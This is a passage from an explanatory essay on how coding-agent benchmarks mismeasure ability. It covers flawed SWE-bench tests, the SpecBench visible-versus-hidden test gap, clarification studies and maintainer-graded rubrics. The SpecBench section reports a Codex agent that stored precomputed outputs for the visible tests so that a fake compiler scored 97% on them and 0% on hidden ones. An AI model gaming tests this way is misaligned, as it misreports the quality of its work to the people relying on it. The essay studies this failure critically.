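Each problem in SWE-bench starts with a real GitHub *issue*, a report of a bug or a missing feature in one of 12 Python projects. The tests come from the code change that the project's developers made to resolve the issue. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the others check that everything else still works. The agent sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so they had no reason to allow for a different one.

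OpenAI tried to remove the resulting errors in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to a problem, and the 500 that survived became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

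| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular detail of the author's solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the request doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, a user wants a diagram tool to show the type annotations in code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the request. An agent that produces correct diagrams but gives its function another name fails before any test runs. In another problem, the request describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three, and the tests check all three.

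The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. The remaining 362 problems presumably contain fewer tests of this kind, since o3 could usually solve them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research group publishes its results, mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the whole set and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Three reviewers checked each problem in 2024 but missed these flaws, perhaps because a function name looks obvious to anyone who has already read the test.

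A model can still pass a test that requires an unstated detail if it has seen the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. So a rising score may partly reflect better knowledge of the original developers' choices. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

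OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken too. This time, the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass, and in 9.4 per cent of the problems this was the fault human engineers named most often. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the benchmark. If 30 per cent of the problems are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

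### Benchmarks that overstate success

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements for benchmarks. *Outcome validity* means that a passing result shows the agent has done the task. *Task validity* means that an agent can do the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They turned these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. The table lists some of the errors they report, including one that other researchers had found in SWE-bench Verified.

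| Benchmark | What agents do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serve airline customers | An agent that returns empty answers succeeds on 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid freelance programming | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics chips | Success rates are 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Performance is overstated by 5.2% |
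| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve GitHub issues | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places are wrong |

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. An agent that does nothing gets credit for refusing, and it outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent. Similarly, a Hopper that stands still can outscore one that hops and falls.

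For code that does calculations, Zhu and colleagues warn against test inputs that can't affect the output. For example, relu, a common function in neural networks, returns 0 for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 passes.

Most of these errors make agents look better than they are, whereas the flaws that OpenAI's engineers found in the 138 problems made them look worse. This is probably because OpenAI started from problems that a model had failed, so it mostly found tests that reject good solutions. Someone who starts from problems that a model passed will find bad solutions that the tests accept. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that agents' scores can overstate the ability a benchmark is meant to measure.

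### Visible and hidden tests

Agents at work often have tests they can run as they write, and they keep revising until the tests pass. *SpecBench*, from May 2026, measures how far such visible tests overstate the quality of the result. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ its share of hidden ones, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

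The benchmark has 30 programs to build, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a full written specification. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine features in ways that the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test uses all three in one query.

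| Program written by an agent | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Genuine compiler for the C language | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| "Compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

In the database, the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added. The two compilers came from the same run of OpenAI's Codex agent. The agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, then ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher.

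The gap tended to grow with the length of the program. Its 90th percentile (the level that only a tenth of runs exceed) rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps because they did better on the hidden tests, since weak and strong models alike scored close to 100 per cent on the visible ones.

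*SpecBench* calls $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", which is a bit misleading because deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from features that didn't work together, and an agent that tried honestly but lacked the skill would produce the same number. The two compilers do fit the formal definition, since the visible tests rank them one way and the hidden tests the other. A small gap doesn't prove quality, as the genuine compiler failed more than half of the hidden tests.

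When the researchers added visible tests that combine features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25 points. They suggest that the compiler agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on tightly connected code. The database agent seems to have already been able to make features work together, and to have lacked only visible tests that checked for it.

### The case for tests

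Training needs a great many scores, and tests can supply them with little human time. If a person spent ten minutes on each of CoderForge-Preview's 258,000 attempts, scoring them all would take 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Having people compare attempts, as they did to rank the Minecraft waterfalls, would be just as slow.

Apart from a few unreliable ones, tests also give the same result every time they run on the same code, in any laboratory. Human reviewers are less consistent. In an experiment described in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68 per cent of them.

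Anyone who doubts a test result can run the test and read the line that failed. Even when the test is wrong, an auditor can find the mistake in its code, such as the requirement for a function called `get_annotation`. An auditor can't do this when a reviewer dislikes a solution for a reason they never write down.

### Asking before coding

In the ratings example, one question would have settled what to return for a product without ratings. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask such questions. A language model shortened the issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out important details. A second model played the user, who had the full text and could answer the agent's questions.

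The agents mostly did not ask questions unless the researchers told them to. When questions were compulsory, agents solved up to 74 per cent more issues than without them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full text of the issues, and the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Knowing when to ask was harder, and only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, were good at telling incomplete requests from complete ones.

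These gains are probably larger than a real user would see. The simulated user answered immediately and could name the files that needed changing. The shortened issues also left out more code and error messages than real vague issues do.

*ClarEval* (2026) similarly found that when an agent gets only one turn, its most common failure is to pick one interpretation without saying so, for instance by taking "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Training can help agents ask first. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, although these were general requests and not programming tasks. But in *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, and the burden on the user grew.

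*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents had worked out before coding with a verified list of what they needed to know. Three agents all did best on the purpose and scope of the request. Codex covered only 42 per cent of the points about code structure and about the same share of those about the meaning of the data. An agent can therefore understand what the user wants and still fail a test because of how its code connects to the rest of the codebase.

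*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wants, so that these questions can't give hints to the copy writing the program.

GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 per cent on understanding the client, but only 67 per cent of its programs passed all their tests. Across nine models the two scores correlated at 0.89. Better understanding may lead to better software, but differences in the models' general ability would produce the same correlation. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage because the requirements came from its own reading of the original conversations between clients and freelancers.

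The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* knows every requirement from the start. Real clients often don't, and an agent can't get an answer from a client who hasn't yet thought about the question. In the Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69 per cent of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

### Grading by what a maintainer would accept

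Another option is to change the grader. In METR's experiment, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes alongside human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness towards human work. METR made this adjustment by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average.

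The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, and the newest model tested was from 2025. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

The maintainers also reviewed some of the changes that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one issue. OpenAI's audit appears to conflict with this result because it counted flawed tests, while METR counted valid solutions that such tests rejected. A test that requires `get_annotation` makes no difference to a solution that is wrong anyway. OpenAI had also selected problems that its model kept failing.

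FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses maintainers' judgement to score code changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task writing a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are *blockers*, and a change that fails any of them scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

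Several of the methods address the errors in the ratings example. The task writer looks for a deliberately wrong solution that passes the tests, then for a valid but unusual one that fails them. A language model can also adapt the tests to the agent's function names, which would have let a good solution without `get_annotation` pass.

Some assumptions remain, however. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, that every warning in a program should use. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the solution fails a blocker. The maintainer had a good reason, since the warning will split in two if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text. Another maintainer might have left a comment and accepted the change.

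This assumption is better than the one about `get_annotation`, because the maintainer cares about split warnings and wrote the criterion down, whereas nobody cared what that function was called. But it is still one person's preference, and it doesn't appear in the request. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is "inherently subjective". The rubric's author also has to decide how many points of readability equal one point of type safety. Hopper's designers faced the same problem with speed and effort.

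Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, gives more weight to what it calls thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. OpenAI's audit counted a case that looks very similar as a flaw, because the tests for the mathematical function covered two faults that the request left out. The difference is supposed to be that in FrontierCode's cases a good programmer could infer the missing requirement from the request and the code, but the grader again decides what can be inferred.

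Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at the launch, scored 45.5 per cent on the new version and 54.6 per cent on the previous one. Cognition says models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67 per cent more files, so the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from these problems.

A benchmark can spare the agent most of this guessing by stating every requirement in the request. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that tells the agent which features to leave out, what the hidden tests compare and how many times faster the new code has to run. This is fairer to the agent, but few users write such detailed requests, and a high score on them doesn't show how an agent would handle the one-line request about ratings.

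Cognition does not plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks, because models could then learn the answers in training. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the maintainers' criteria the way OpenAI's engineers checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's page on the earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, carries the label "Not enough info".
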